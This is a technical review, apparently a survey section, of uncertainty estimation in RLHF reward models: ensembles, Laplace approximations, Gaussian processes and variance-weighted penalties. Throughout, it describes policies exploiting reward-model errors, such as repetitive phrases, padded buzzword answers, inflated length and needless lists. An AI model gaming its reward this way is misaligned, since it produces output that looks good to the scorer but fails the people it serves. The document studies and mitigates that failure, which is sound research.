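When a task has only a few states or features, a Bayesian method doesn't need a neural network. In *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019) studied tasks with a finite number of states and actions, where each state-action pair has its own unknown reward. A person compares whole trajectories, and the method has to infer which steps made one better than another.

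Suppose one trajectory takes action a three times and action b once in the same state, and another takes a once and b three times. Their returns differ by 2(r_b − r_a), so the comparison is informative about the difference between the two rewards but not about their sum. Bayesian linear regression on the visit counts correctly narrows the posterior for the difference and leaves the sum as uncertain as before.

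Novoseller and colleagues use the posterior for exploration. In each round, their algorithm draws two samples of the rewards and the environment's dynamics, computes the best policy for each sample, and runs both policies. A person then picks the trajectory they prefer. An action with an uncertain reward sometimes gets a high value in a sample, so the algorithm tries it. A conservative score would steer the policy away from such actions.

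With Bayesian linear regression, the average shortfall from the best policy provably goes to zero eventually, assuming that the probability of preferring one trajectory to another is linear in the difference between their returns. The approach was also tested with other models for assigning credit and was competitive with existing methods, but the guarantee does not cover those models.

Bıyık and colleagues tested their 2020 Gaussian process reward model in two simulations and on a real robot arm that played mini-golf. They compared it with a linear reward model and with the same Gaussian process trained on random pairs, but not with an ensemble, dropout or any other neural network. The robot performed the shot with the highest learned reward, without any reinforcement learning.

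In the two simulated tasks, driving and tossing an object into a basket, the team measured only how well each model predicted preferences. The Gaussian process did better than the linear model when the true reward was a quadratic function of the features, and eventually matched it when the true reward was linear. Actively chosen pairs led to better predictions than random ones, but this depended on the test set. Most random trajectories are dull, such as a car that barely moves, so the team picked test trajectories that differed from one another. They warn that with too many test trajectories, random pairs can look as good as actively chosen ones or better, because dull trajectories then dominate both the training and the test data.

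In the mini-golf task, ten people each assigned scores from 2 to 9 to eight targets and then compared pairs of shots. Each model learned from 15 comparisons per person. The team measured the model's accuracy on five further comparisons, and each person rated the model's best shot on a nine-point scale.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Rating of the best shot |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, active pairs | 0.74 | 6.9 |
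| Gaussian process, random pairs | 0.62 | 5.1 |
| Linear, active pairs | 0.62 | 3.4 |

The linear model and the Gaussian process with random pairs were equally accurate, but people rated the linear model's shots much lower. A linear function of speed and angle always has its maximum at the edge of the robot's range, so the linear model's best shot could never be aimed at a target in the middle, even after the model had learned roughly which shots a person liked. The accuracies are rough because there were only five test comparisons per person (the standard errors are 0.06 to 0.07 for these two models), but more training comparisons would not remove the restriction on the linear model's best shot.

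## Optimizing language models against a simulated true reward

No simulator can supply the true reward for text. People can judge responses, but measuring overoptimization takes many thousands of judgments throughout training. Gao and colleagues therefore used a large reward model in place of human judges. Its score is the simulated true reward, and researchers can compute it for every response a policy writes.

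### A large model as the judge

The design has five steps:

1. The starting policy writes two responses to each prompt.
2. The judge scores both, and the higher-scoring response counts as the preferred one.
3. A much smaller reward model learns from these preferences, without seeing the judge's scores.
4. Best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning optimizes the policy against the small model.
5. The judge scores the policy's new responses.

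Gao and colleagues simulated the true reward with a 6-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 comparisons and held back another 10,000 for validation.

Every response gets a learned reward and a simulated true reward. When a policy exploits an error in the reward model, the learned reward is high and the simulated true reward is low. Yang and colleagues give an example from a policy they trained for too long. The prompt asked for a company that gives back to the community, and the policy answered with a long string of phrases like "ensure quality and quality". The learned reward for this response was 7.1, and the simulated true reward was −0.9.

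The labels do not record how strong a preference is. Two responses that the judge scores at 1.00 and 1.01 produce the same kind of label as two that it scores at 1 and 5. Training on such labels does not teach a reward model to be less confident about close pairs, and Gao and colleagues note that its probabilities are miscalibrated. They corrected this after training by rescaling each small model's scores to fit the judge's probabilities. Like temperature scaling, this correction does not affect best-of-n sampling.

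To measure best-of-n sampling for many values of n, the studies draw one pool of N responses per prompt and sort it by learned reward. The response in position i, counting from the lowest, then gets the weight

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This weight is the probability that the response would be the best of n random draws from the pool. With four responses and n = 2, the weights are 0, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. One pool therefore gives the whole curve, although a large pool still takes a lot of compute. Coste and colleagues needed about 700 GPU-hours to generate and score 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts.

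With this design, Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models suffered less overoptimization. Policy size had much less effect. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher true reward than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but the gap between learned and true reward was almost the same for both. They ran only single reward models, so the design had not yet been tested with uncertainty estimates.

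### Five reward models instead of one

Coste and colleagues ran that test with ensembles in 2023. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, most of their reward models had 44 million, and the simulated true reward came from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences. Each ensemble had five members. They were trained on the same 46,000 prompts and differed only in the starting weights of the last layer and the order of the training data. The team tested ensembles with and without 25% label noise, and when there was noise, all five members were trained on the same wrong labels.

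The team compared three ways to combine the ensemble members' rewards: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance. Suppose all five members give a good response a reward of 1, but one member gives a bad response 6 and the other four give it 0.5.

| Score | Good response | Bad response |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1.6 |
| Minimum | 1 | 0.5 |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 1 | −0.82 |

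A policy that optimizes the mean would choose the bad response, because one member's large error lifts that response's average above the good one's. A policy that optimizes either conservative score would choose the good response. If all five members had given the bad response 1.6, a policy optimizing any of these scores would have chosen it.

With best-of-12,500 sampling, all three scores did better than the average result for a single reward model. The gain in true reward reached about 30% without label noise and about 75% with it (70% in the abstract). The two conservative scores showed no overoptimization, but the mean overoptimized when the labels were noisy.

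Percentage gains are hard to interpret because they depend on the reward's zero point. The team also calculated how often each ensemble's final response beat a single model's response according to the judge. The table gives these win rates, in percent, for reward models trained on noisy labels.

| Optimization and reward model size | Mean | Mean minus 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-12,500, 7 million | 57.7 | 61.3 |
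| Best-of-12,500, 44 million | 57.8 | 58.2 |
| Best-of-12,500, 1.3 billion | 72.3 | 73.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, 7 million | 50.8 | 59.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, 1.3 billion | 56.2 | 63.1 |

In best-of-n sampling, most of the improvement came from averaging five models, which needs no uncertainty estimate. The variance penalty added 0.4 to 3.6 points. In reinforcement learning it added 7 to 8 points, so the case for using the members' disagreement is stronger there. The reinforcement learning differences are less certain, however, because the win rates have standard deviations of 3 to 4 points. Win rates also ignore the size of each win or loss. That may be why the mean's win rate is almost as high as the penalty's at 44 million parameters, even though the mean's true reward had started to fall.

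Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n sampling. Without a KL penalty, the conservative scores reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of true reward. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, and the final true reward was much lower.

A penalty of 0.01 is very weak. At the exact optimum, one extra point of learned reward would multiply a response's odds by about 10⁴³, compared with about 148 for a penalty of 0.2. Training stops long before a policy reaches that optimum, so the small penalty probably works by making the policy change more slowly. When the team extended training with ensembles from 3,000 to 10,000 steps, the true reward stayed close to its best level, so the ensemble results did not depend on stopping at the right moment.

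The team also tracked disagreement between the ensemble members during reinforcement learning. With noisy labels, the variance between their rewards rose to about 2.5 times its initial value when the policy optimized the mean reward. With a variance penalty of λ = 0.1, it rose by only about 20%. Optimizing the mean therefore moves a policy towards responses on which the members disagree, and the penalty largely prevents this.

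The results were not very sensitive to the settings. Four ensemble members did noticeably better than three, but a fifth added little, and most reasonable values of λ worked. Ensembles kept their advantage with 35% label noise. However, the team used the judge's scores to choose the best λ and the best KL penalty for each method. Without a judge, making these choices would require new human labels.

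Coste and colleagues did not measure calibration. They did compare the validation losses of five nearly identical single models with the models' later behavior, and the losses did not predict which models would overoptimize. The 44-million-parameter model with the highest loss showed no overoptimization in best-of-n sampling, while some with lower losses did. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence of a link between validation loss and robustness, but across models of very different sizes and training sets.

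### Choosing the strength of the penalty

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three of these scores from one formula. They ran no experiments. They imagine an adversary who can replace the estimated distribution of a response's reward with a worse one but pays β times the KL divergence between the two. The lowest value that the adversary can reach is

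−β · log(average of e^(−r/β))

with the average taken over the ensemble members or over posterior samples. As β grows, changes become too expensive and the formula approaches the mean. As β shrinks to zero, it approaches the minimum. If the rewards are Gaussian, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

For the bad response in the example above, the formula gives 1.38 at β = 10 and 0.72 at β = 1. Under the adversary, the good response is therefore the better choice at β = 1 but not at β = 10. The Gaussian version gives −0.82 at β = 1, which is lower than any member's score. Hahami and colleagues point out that no distribution over the members' scores could justify that value. The Gaussian version overcorrects because the five scores include one extreme outlier and so are far from Gaussian.

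Hahami and colleagues propose setting this β equal to the weight of the KL penalty to avoid tuning λ. Coste and colleagues' results do not support that choice. With a KL weight of 0.01, λ would be 50 and the bad response would score about −240, whereas the values of λ that worked in practice were 0.1 and 0.5. Hahami and colleagues say that the two weights have different roles and need not be equal, but if they differ, λ needs tuning again.

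Their paper also includes a derivation without an adversary. It treats the policy's choice as Bayesian inference, weighting a response with reward r in proportion to e^(r/β). Averaging this weight over an uncertain reward favors high values, so in the Gaussian case the variance divided by 2β is *added* to the mean. The same posterior can therefore justify a penalty for uncertainty if one assumes an adversary, or a bonus if one does not. Policy training resembles an adversary because it favors responses whose reward is overestimated, which is a reason to prefer the penalty.

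### Laplace approximations, alone and with ensembles

A Laplace approximation estimates uncertainty from one trained reward model, so it takes less compute than an ensemble. Yang and colleagues tested it in 2024 with the same judge as Coste and colleagues and a policy of the same size. Their reward model was a 70-million-parameter language model with LoRA adapters. They drew 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and chose among them by best-of-n sampling.

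With a single reward model and no penalty, the true reward eventually fell as n grew. Subtracting a multiple of the Laplace standard deviation or variance improved the results considerably. The two penalties performed similarly, though the variance penalty may have done slightly better at small n. An ensemble scored by its mean also did much better than the single model, and adding the Laplace penalty to the ensemble improved it further. Yang and colleagues plot these results without giving numbers, so the size of each gain is uncertain.

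The experiments show that a Laplace penalty helps both a single model and an ensemble, but not whether Laplace variance or disagreement among ensemble members is the better source of uncertainty. One set of plots compares the single model with and without Laplace, and another compares the single model, the ensemble, and the ensemble with Laplace. No plot compares the single model with Laplace to the ensemble without it. The ensemble also used only the mean of its members' scores, although Coste and colleagues had found that conservative scores, which account for disagreement, resisted overoptimization better. A fairer comparison would penalize one ensemble for its members' disagreement and another for its Laplace variance.

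Yang and colleagues report no calibration results for their reward models. They observe that the penalty grew with n and take this as a sign that the approximation detects unfamiliar responses. This is encouraging, but the penalty would also grow if best-of-n sampling selected responses that were both unusual and good. The improvement in true reward is better evidence that the penalty fell on the right responses.

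The paper also claims in its conclusion that the Laplace penalty gave the highest true reward in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. Its results section covers only best-of-n sampling, so the paper gives no data for this claim. Reinforcement learning would be a harder test because it can move a policy much further than best-of-n sampling can.

### Sharing most of an ensemble's weights

Sharing weights reduces the computing resources an ensemble needs but may make its members too alike. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, tested the least demanding version, in which three linear heads share one language model. Training adjusted both the shared model and the heads. They compared this ensemble with three separate reward models and with a single one, all with 1.3 billion parameters. The judge had 6.7 billion parameters.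 Both ensembles used the lowest of their members' scores as the reward for reinforcement learning.

With the single model, overoptimization lowered the true reward. The three heads prevented much of this decline and reached a true reward similar to that of the three separate models, averaged over three seeds. They also needed only one pass through the training data, compared with three for each separate model. This reduces compute further, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the shorter training from that of the heads. Coste and colleagues reported a noticeable gain from a fourth member, but Ahmed and colleagues cite them as finding no gain from a fourth or fifth, and give this as their reason for using three.

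Ahmed and colleagues evaluated both calibration and the resulting policies. They calculated preference probabilities from the heads in several ways, including the mean and the minimum. They found that the minimum was miscalibrated, since its most confident predictions were right more often than their probabilities implied. One would expect this, because if three heads give an answer probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8, and such answers are right 90% of the time, the minimum of 0.8 is too low.

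They still preferred the minimum for training the policy, and suggest that its pessimism acts as regularization. Their results show that training on a miscalibrated score can produce a good policy. The main experiment did not include a policy trained on the heads' mean, so it cannot show whether a better-calibrated score would have produced a worse policy.

LoRA adapters are a compromise between separate models and separate heads. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, compared ensembles of adapters with ensembles that differ only in the last layer. According to Yang and colleagues' summary, the adapter ensembles improved best-of-n sampling about as much as full ensembles did, while the last-layer ensembles improved it little. *UMM-RM* (2025), which merges several expert networks into one reward model,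 cites the study as evidence that adapters resist exploitation better. *RewardUQ* notes that the study measured only the resulting performance and did not analyze the uncertainty estimates.

These findings seem to conflict with Ahmed and colleagues' success with linear heads. Differences in set-up may explain the conflict, since Ahmed and colleagues trained the shared language model together with its heads, used reinforcement learning, and took the minimum of the heads' rewards. Gleave and Irving also used models with a common origin, but they fine-tuned each copy separately and found only a weak correlation between disagreement and error. Knowing whether an ensemble's members share weights is therefore not enough to predict whether the ensemble will help a policy.

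### Collecting new labels during training

All of these experiments kept the reward models fixed while the policy changed. In practice, developers often collect labels on the new policy's responses, retrain the reward model and repeat. Coste and colleagues left open whether ensembles would still help in that case. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) partly answer this question in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*.

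The team ran four rounds with the same 7-billion-parameter judge, a 410-million-parameter policy and 70-million-parameter reward models. In each round, the judge labeled responses to 1,000 prompts. The team could then train the next reward model on the latest labels, on a sample from all rounds, or on all labels so far. It could also combine the reward models from successive rounds by taking their mean or minimum, or by averaging their weights. Most results come from eight seeds.

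Keeping all the labels worked best. In the first round, the true reward collapsed below zero once the KL distance passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at large distances, whichever method the team used to combine the labels. Taking the mean of the successive reward models was no better than using the latest one alone. With reward models of 160 million parameters, however, the mean and the minimum improved more than the other methods and came close to keeping all the labels.

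Unlike in Coste and colleagues' ensembles, each member here was trained on a different policy's responses, so the older members had no training labels for the kind of response they were now scoring. Averaging their scores with the newest model's can dilute the most relevant information. The weak result for the mean therefore applies to reusing old reward models and does not show that training five new models each round would fail.

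Gao and colleagues predicted the effect of repeated rounds from their curve for reinforcement learning. If the policy covers a distance d in k equal steps, and each new reward model starts a fresh curve, the true reward rises by an extra b·d·log k. The second round adds 0.69 b·d, the third 0.41 b·d and the fourth 0.29 b·d. Wolf and colleagues also saw diminishing gains, with little improvement after the third round. But the prediction assumes that each round continues from the previous round's policy, while Wolf and colleagues' most reliable method restarted from the original policy every time, because policies that had already overoptimized seldom recovered.

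Some overoptimization remained after four rounds with every method. More labels reduced it most, and for the smaller reward models, combining old models did not make up for having fewer labels.

### Calibrated intervals in the policy update

Pan and colleagues propose reducing the influence of uncertain responses on training, rather than giving them conservatively low scores. Their method changes GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. GRPO's update for a response is proportional to its advantage, (r − μ)/σ, where r is the response's reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards.

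An error in one reward can distort the advantages of the whole group. In the paper's illustration, a user asks for a brief tip. A good response scores 8, while a padded one full of buzzwords scores 20. The padded response raises the group's mean to 9, so the good response gets an advantage of −0.15, while the padded one gets 1.66. Training would then make the good response less likely.

Pan and colleagues convert the width of each response's conformal interval into a noise variance n². They subtract the average noise variance from the group's variance to estimate s², the variance of the true rewards, and replace the advantage with

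s² / (s² + n²) · (r − μ) / s

Suppose n² is 160 for the padded response and 0 for the other three. The average noise variance is then 40 and the group's variance is about 44, so s² is about 4. The padded response's advantage falls from 1.66 to 0.13, but the good response's advantage changes from −0.15 to −0.5, because μ is still 9 and s is smaller than σ. The correction removes most of the advantage gained by exploiting an error but can penalize good responses in the same group more. Giving uncertain responses less weight in the mean would address this.

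According to the paper's abstract, the method reduces reward hacking, but the team experimented only on fixed data and left wider tests of policy training to future work. They ranked held-out responses by each method's own uncertainty and measured the squared error of the predicted rating on the more certain half.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half, no uncertainty | 0.611 | 1.481 | 0.173 |
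| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.437 | 0.949 | 0.073 |
| Ensemble | 0.433 | 0.473 | 0.110 |
| Pan and colleagues' method | 0.387 | 0.383 | 0.013 |

Dropout and the ensemble both did better than random selection, but neither beat the other on all three datasets. The new method had the lowest error on each dataset, but part of its lead may come from better predictions, since each method was scored on its own predicted ratings. The test also covers only responses like those in the training data.

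Other methods train policies on a predicted distribution of rewards. Hahami and colleagues describe two of them. Dorka's 2024 method learns quantiles of the reward and optimizes the lower ones, and a 2025 method by Sun and colleagues penalizes a policy for the spread of the predicted distribution. *RewardUQ* classifies models that predict a mean and a variance in this way as estimating label noise, so penalties based on them may fail to penalize unfamiliar responses.

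### Dropout and Gaussian processes

Researchers have used dropout reward models for language mainly to select or weight data. *RewardUQ* lists one study that used their uncertainty to choose examples for policy training and another that used it to weight preference labels. *UMM-RM* describes a related method, PIRA, which averages the reward over several evaluation instructions and several random outputs of the final layer. This resembles Monte Carlo dropout, but it discards the spread of the rewards, which a conservative score would use.

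Gaussian processes have guided the training of language models in scientific design, where a program can measure the true reward. *POETS* (Menet, Krause and Rahimi, 2026) uses one such method, ToSFiT, as a baseline for tasks such as protein search and quantum circuit design. ToSFiT fits a Gaussian process to the rewards measured so far. It then trains the language model to imitate Thompson sampling, which draws a possible reward function from the posterior and acts as if it were correct. ToSFiT uses a variational approximation for the policy, but its reward model is still a Gaussian process.

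Uncertainty encourages exploration in these tasks, as in Novoseller and colleagues' algorithm. If the reward model overrates a molecule, the next measurement reveals the error. With a fixed reward model and no new labels, favoring uncertain responses would lead a policy to responses that the model overrates.

*POETS* trains an ensemble of policies instead of a separate reward model. The policies share a language model and differ in small adapters on the last layer, and each policy's implied reward is derived from how much it has raised a response's probability. Using sixteen policies added only 7.7% to the running time. On molecular design tasks, Menet and colleagues report an almost perfect correlation between the variance of these implied rewards and their squared error. This is far higher than the 0.36 that Gleave and Irving found for summaries, although the two studies used different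 correlation measures. *POETS* collects new measurements on the responses its policies generate, so the ensemble has data on the kinds of response it is scoring.

### Errors that a simulated judge misses

The studies with a simulated true reward support ensembles most strongly. Ensembles reduced exploitation of reward errors in both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, and taking the minimum of the members' rewards or penalizing their variance was safer than taking the mean. One study of best-of-n sampling supports Laplace approximations. The table omits dropout and variational reward models because none of these studies trained a policy on one.

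| Study | Small reward models | Judge | Optimization | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-3, 3 million to 3 billion | GPT-3, 6 billion | Both | Corrected afterwards |
| Coste and colleagues | Pythia, 7 million to 1.3 billion | LLaMA, 7 billion | Both | Not measured |
| Yang and colleagues | Pythia, 70 million | LLaMA, 7 billion | Best-of-n | Not measured |
| Ahmed and colleagues | OPT, 1.3 billion | OPT, 6.7 billion | Reinforcement learning | Plotted |
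| Wolf and colleagues | Pythia, 70 and 160 million | LLaMA, 7 billion | Reinforcement learning | Not measured |

Three of the five studies used the same judge, the same collection of prompts and the same family of small models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be. If this particular judge happens to give low scores to the responses on which small Pythia models disagree, all three would overstate the benefit of penalizing disagreement.

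Like Gleave and Irving's oracle, a judge cannot detect an error it shares with the small model, so a policy that exploits the error appears to improve. Gao and colleagues warn that results like theirs may not carry over to human judges because of correlations between reward models. The risk seems greatest when the judge and the small model belong to the same family, as they did in the studies by Gao and colleagues and by Ahmed and colleagues.

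Simulated label noise is simpler than human disagreement. Coste and colleagues mislabeled a fixed share of comparisons, whereas people disagree more about close pairs and may all make the same mistake about a persuasive wrong answer. Gao and colleagues stress that their design measures the mismatch between a reward model and its labels but not the mismatch between the labels and what people want. They also caution that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that can.

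Coste and colleagues print some of the final responses, which show that a response can score highly despite factual errors. One prompt asked for the airport closest to Seattle. Five of the responses chosen or trained with ensembles named Seattle-Tacoma International Airport but put it 10.7, 17.6, 23.7, 43 and 70 miles away, so at least four gave a wrong distance. All five are fluent and on topic, and unless the judge's score depends on whether the distance is correct, the experiment will not detect an exploited error in any of them.

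## Experiments with human preference data

When a simulated judge supplies the labels, any bias in its judgments counts as quality. Human labels remove that circularity if someone also checks the policy's outputs with a judge not trained on those labels. The studies below estimated uncertainty with ensembles. None trained a policy on a Gaussian process, Laplace, variational or dropout reward model, and most used another language model to judge the results.

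### Five separate pretraining runs

In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues tested Gleave and Irving's suspicion that shared pretraining makes ensemble members too alike. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. The five runs differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task. The resulting 25 reward models for each task and size were almost equally accurate but often preferred different responses.

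There were three tasks:

- **Reddit summaries:** people compared two summaries of a post.
- **Dialogue:** people compared two replies from a digital assistant.
- **News summaries:** the reward model judged whether an article supported a summary. It learned from pairs of texts labeled by whether one follows from the other, not from comparisons.

An ensemble with separate pretraining has one member from each of the five runs, while an ensemble with shared pretraining has five members from the same run.

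Reward models from the same pretraining run tend to make the same errors. In one test, a 3-billion-parameter reward model was used to pick the best of 64 Reddit summaries, which raised the average reward by 2.21 points on its own scores. The gain was 1.96 points when scored by models from the same pretraining run, and 1.68 when scored by models from other runs. Some drop from 2.21 would appear even if the models' errors were independent, because picking the highest-scoring summary favors those that the first model overrates. But the 0.28-point difference between the two groups suggests that models from the same run shared some of the first model's errors.

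Eisenstein and colleagues discuss a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate parts of a human preference dataset, optimized a policy against one and scored it with the other. The policy improved on both scores, but the scores diverged as it moved away from its starting point. Both reward models had the same pretraining data, so the second may have missed errors that it shared with the first.

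### Choosing the best of 64 summaries

To test whether ensembles helped, the team fine-tuned T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model, on the same preference data and used it as a judge. The win rate is the share of prompts for which this judge scored the chosen response above one from the starting policy. The table gives win rates in percent for best-of-64 sampling on Reddit summaries and best-of-32 on dialogue. Each ensemble scored responses by the mean of its members' rewards.

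| Task and reward model size | Single model | Shared pretraining | Separate pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 68.5 | 70.0 | 72.1 |
| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 |
| Dialogue, 220 million | 72.7 | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 75.9 | 77.6 | 79.2 |
| Dialogue, 3 billion | 77.9 | 80.5 | 81.6 |

Ensembles of separately pretrained models did best in every row of the table. On summaries, separate pretraining at least roughly doubled the gain from ensembling. Five separately pretrained models of 770 million parameters each (3.85 billion in total) did no better on summaries than a single model of 3 billion parameters, but slightly better on dialogue.

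Most of the benefit came from averaging the members' scores, as in Coste and colleagues' best-of-n experiments with simulated labels. Penalizing disagreement between members added little. For the largest models on summaries, the mean of a separately pretrained ensemble gave a win rate of 90.0%, compared with 89.5% for the mean minus the standard deviation and 88.3% for the minimum. These two conservative scores beat the mean only for the smallest models, by at most about a percentage point.

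### Reinforcement learning under two judges

Best-of-64 sampling moves a policy only a short way, with a KL divergence of about 3.2 according to the formula. Reinforcement learning moved policies much further, and overoptimization appeared. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy for 20,000 steps at each KL penalty weight. Each cell below gives the T5-XXL judge's average reward under a stronger penalty, then under a weaker one. The weights are 0.03 and 0.01 for summaries, and 0.05 and 0.025 for dialogue. A lower second number means the extra optimization did harm.

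| Task and reward model size | Single model | Shared pretraining | Separate pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | −0.46 / −1.78 | −0.46 / −1.31 | −0.34 / −0.82 |
| Summaries, 770 million | 1.51 / 1.43 | 1.66 / 1.56 | 1.85 / 2.04 |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 1.59 / 1.73 | 2.09 / 2.36 | 2.00 / 2.37 |
| Dialogue, 220 million | 1.03 / −0.35 | 1.50 / 0.04 | 1.75 / 1.22 |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 1.83 / 1.51 | 2.09 / 2.20 | 2.10 / 2.29 |
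| Dialogue, 3 billion | 2.02 / 2.32 | 2.15 / 2.48 | 2.20 / 2.55 |

With separate pretraining, the reward fell only for the smallest models. With a single model, it also fell at 770 million parameters. On dialogue, the reward for the largest single model fell slightly when the team weakened the penalty further, to 0.01.

Separate pretraining mattered less at the largest size. On summaries, the two kinds of ensemble tied when scored by their means. The paper plots the median instead, and on that measure separate pretraining led 2.43 to 2.21 at the weaker penalty. Equal penalties do not guarantee equal KL distances, so these numbers are only a rough guide to how efficiently each ensemble used its KL distance.

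Subtracting the standard deviation had no consistent effect. For the smallest models on dialogue, under the weaker penalty, it raised the shared-pretraining ensemble's result from 0.04 to 0.24 but lowered the separately pretrained ensemble's from 1.22 to 0.64. Coste and colleagues, by contrast, had found a clear benefit from penalizing variance in reinforcement learning.

The T5-XXL judge was trained on the same human comparisons as the reward models, so it may share their errors. The team added a second judge, PaLM-2, a general language model not trained on the preference data. PaLM-2 compared each response with one from the starting policy, in both orders to cancel any preference for the first position. The team took a majority vote over eight samples per order. This takes a lot of compute, so the team ran it only for the largest reward models.

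Ensembles also beat single models on both tasks when PaLM-2 was the judge. In best-of-n sampling, separate pretraining significantly outperformed shared pretraining on summaries but not on dialogue. In reinforcement learning, policies trained with separately pretrained ensembles matched or beat the alternatives and stayed closer to the starting policy.

However, evaluation with PaLM-2 showed more exploitation than evaluation with T5-XXL, with win rates that fell as the KL distance grew. A likely reason is that T5-XXL was trained on the same preference labels as the reward models, while PaLM-2 was not. If those labels slightly favor longer summaries, T5-XXL can learn to reward length just as the reward models do. PaLM-2 may have its own biases, but the policy did not train on labels that contain them.

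### Errors that all members rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues also identified five ways in which the policies' text had drifted from the starting policy's text. They tracked each one during training against the mean of a separately pretrained ensemble of 770-million-parameter models.

| Task | Change during training | Pattern in the labeled comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Lists appear in about 50% of answers | About 8% of preferred and rejected answers contain lists |
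| Reddit summaries | Length doubles | Preferred summaries are slightly longer |
| Reddit summaries | The longest sequence shared with the post doubles | Preferred summaries copy slightly more |
| News summaries | Summaries become shorter | No comparisons |
| News summaries | Fewer numbers appear | No comparisons |

These changes have different causes. People slightly preferred longer summaries and copying, and training exaggerated these preferences far beyond anything in the data. Lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so the labels gave no obvious reason to favor them. For news, a short, vague summary makes few claims that the article could contradict. The reward model may correctly score such a summary as supported by the article, but the reward doesn't measure whether the summary is informative, and estimating the model's uncertainty would not change that.

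The T5-XXL judge gave the policy whose summaries doubled in length a score of 2.04, the highest in its row of the reinforcement learning table. That policy was trained with the weaker penalty. Longer summaries are not necessarily worse, but the judge was trained on the same data as the reward models, so its score is weak evidence of whether these summaries are good.

Lists rose to about half of the answers when the team trained a policy on the ensemble. When it trained a policy on each of the five members separately, lists rose that much for only three of them. Using the members' minimum score or penalizing disagreement might have limited this change, but the team tracked lists only for the ensemble that used the mean. On news, the policies trained on each member all wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, so combining the scores differently would probably have changed little. Ensembles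 also gave only small gains on the news task, with little difference between shared and separate pretraining. The team suggests that every model learned the same simple strategy of writing less.

Their general explanation is that ensembles disagree most near the boundary between good and bad responses, where slightly different models can classify the same response differently. During training, a policy can move far beyond that boundary, to responses on which all members extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The team expects Monte Carlo dropout to have the same weakness and suggests methods that account for distance from the labeled data, such as Gaussian processes, but it tested neither.

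### Why simulated labels gave better results

Coste and colleagues' ensembles shared their pretraining, yet with a small KL penalty they eliminated overoptimization. Several differences in design may explain the contrast.

In Coste and colleagues' experiment, the judge also supplied the labels, so the experiment could detect only errors in learning from those labels. These errors tend to vary between reward models, so an ensemble can reduce them. When humans supply the labels and PaLM-2 is the judge, a bias in the labels can also show up as an error.

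This does not explain why rewards fell even when scored by the T5-XXL judge, which was trained on the same labels. The amount of optimization probably matters here. Coste and colleagues trained most policies for 3,000 steps and tracked the reward during training. Eisenstein and colleagues trained for 20,000 steps at every penalty and scored the final version of each policy, reasoning that a policy stopped early may not have reached the best reward available at its KL distance.

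The two studies hardly conflict on best-of-n sampling. Eisenstein and colleagues sampled up to 64 responses and saw improvement throughout, while Coste and colleagues sampled up to 12,500. Conservative scores helped more in the Coste study, perhaps partly because there were more extreme responses to guard against at 12,500.

### Moving less where reward models disagree

An ensemble's variance can also control how far a policy moves. *Towards Reliable Alignment* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024) multiplies the KL penalty for each response by a measure of how much the reward models disagree. The policy can then move freely towards responses on which the models agree, but faces a larger penalty for moving towards those on which they disagree.

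The ensemble consisted of ten linear reward heads on one frozen Gemma model. The heads were trained on about 50,000 comparisons from eight public datasets, not all of them labeled by people. The variance of the ten rewards for a response ranged from about 3 to 14, so the penalty differed substantially between responses.

The derivation gives the optimal policy as the starting probability of each response times e^(r/(βσ²)), rescaled to sum to one, where r is the reward and σ² is its variance. This formula cannot be right in general, because rewards learned from comparisons include an arbitrary added constant, and the formula's result depends on that constant. Take β = 1 and two equally likely responses that both score 2, one with variance 1 and the other with variance 4. The formula makes the first 4.5 times as likely as the second. Adding 5 to both rewards raises the factor to 190, although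 it does not change how the responses compare. The derivation omits a constant that must be subtracted from r before dividing by the variance. The training runs do not use the formula, so this error does not affect their results.

The 2024 experiment trained 40 GPT-2 policies with the variance-weighted penalty and 40 with the standard one, adjusted so that both groups moved equally far on average. The policies added up to ten tokens (words or pieces of words) to the openings of film reviews. In 2025, *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* repeated the comparison with 80 policies per group and prompts from chat benchmarks. An 8-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true reward in both experiments.

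| Result | Standard penalty | Variance-weighted penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean true reward, 2024 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| Variance between policies, 2024 | 0.06 | 0.012 |
| Mean true reward, 2025 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
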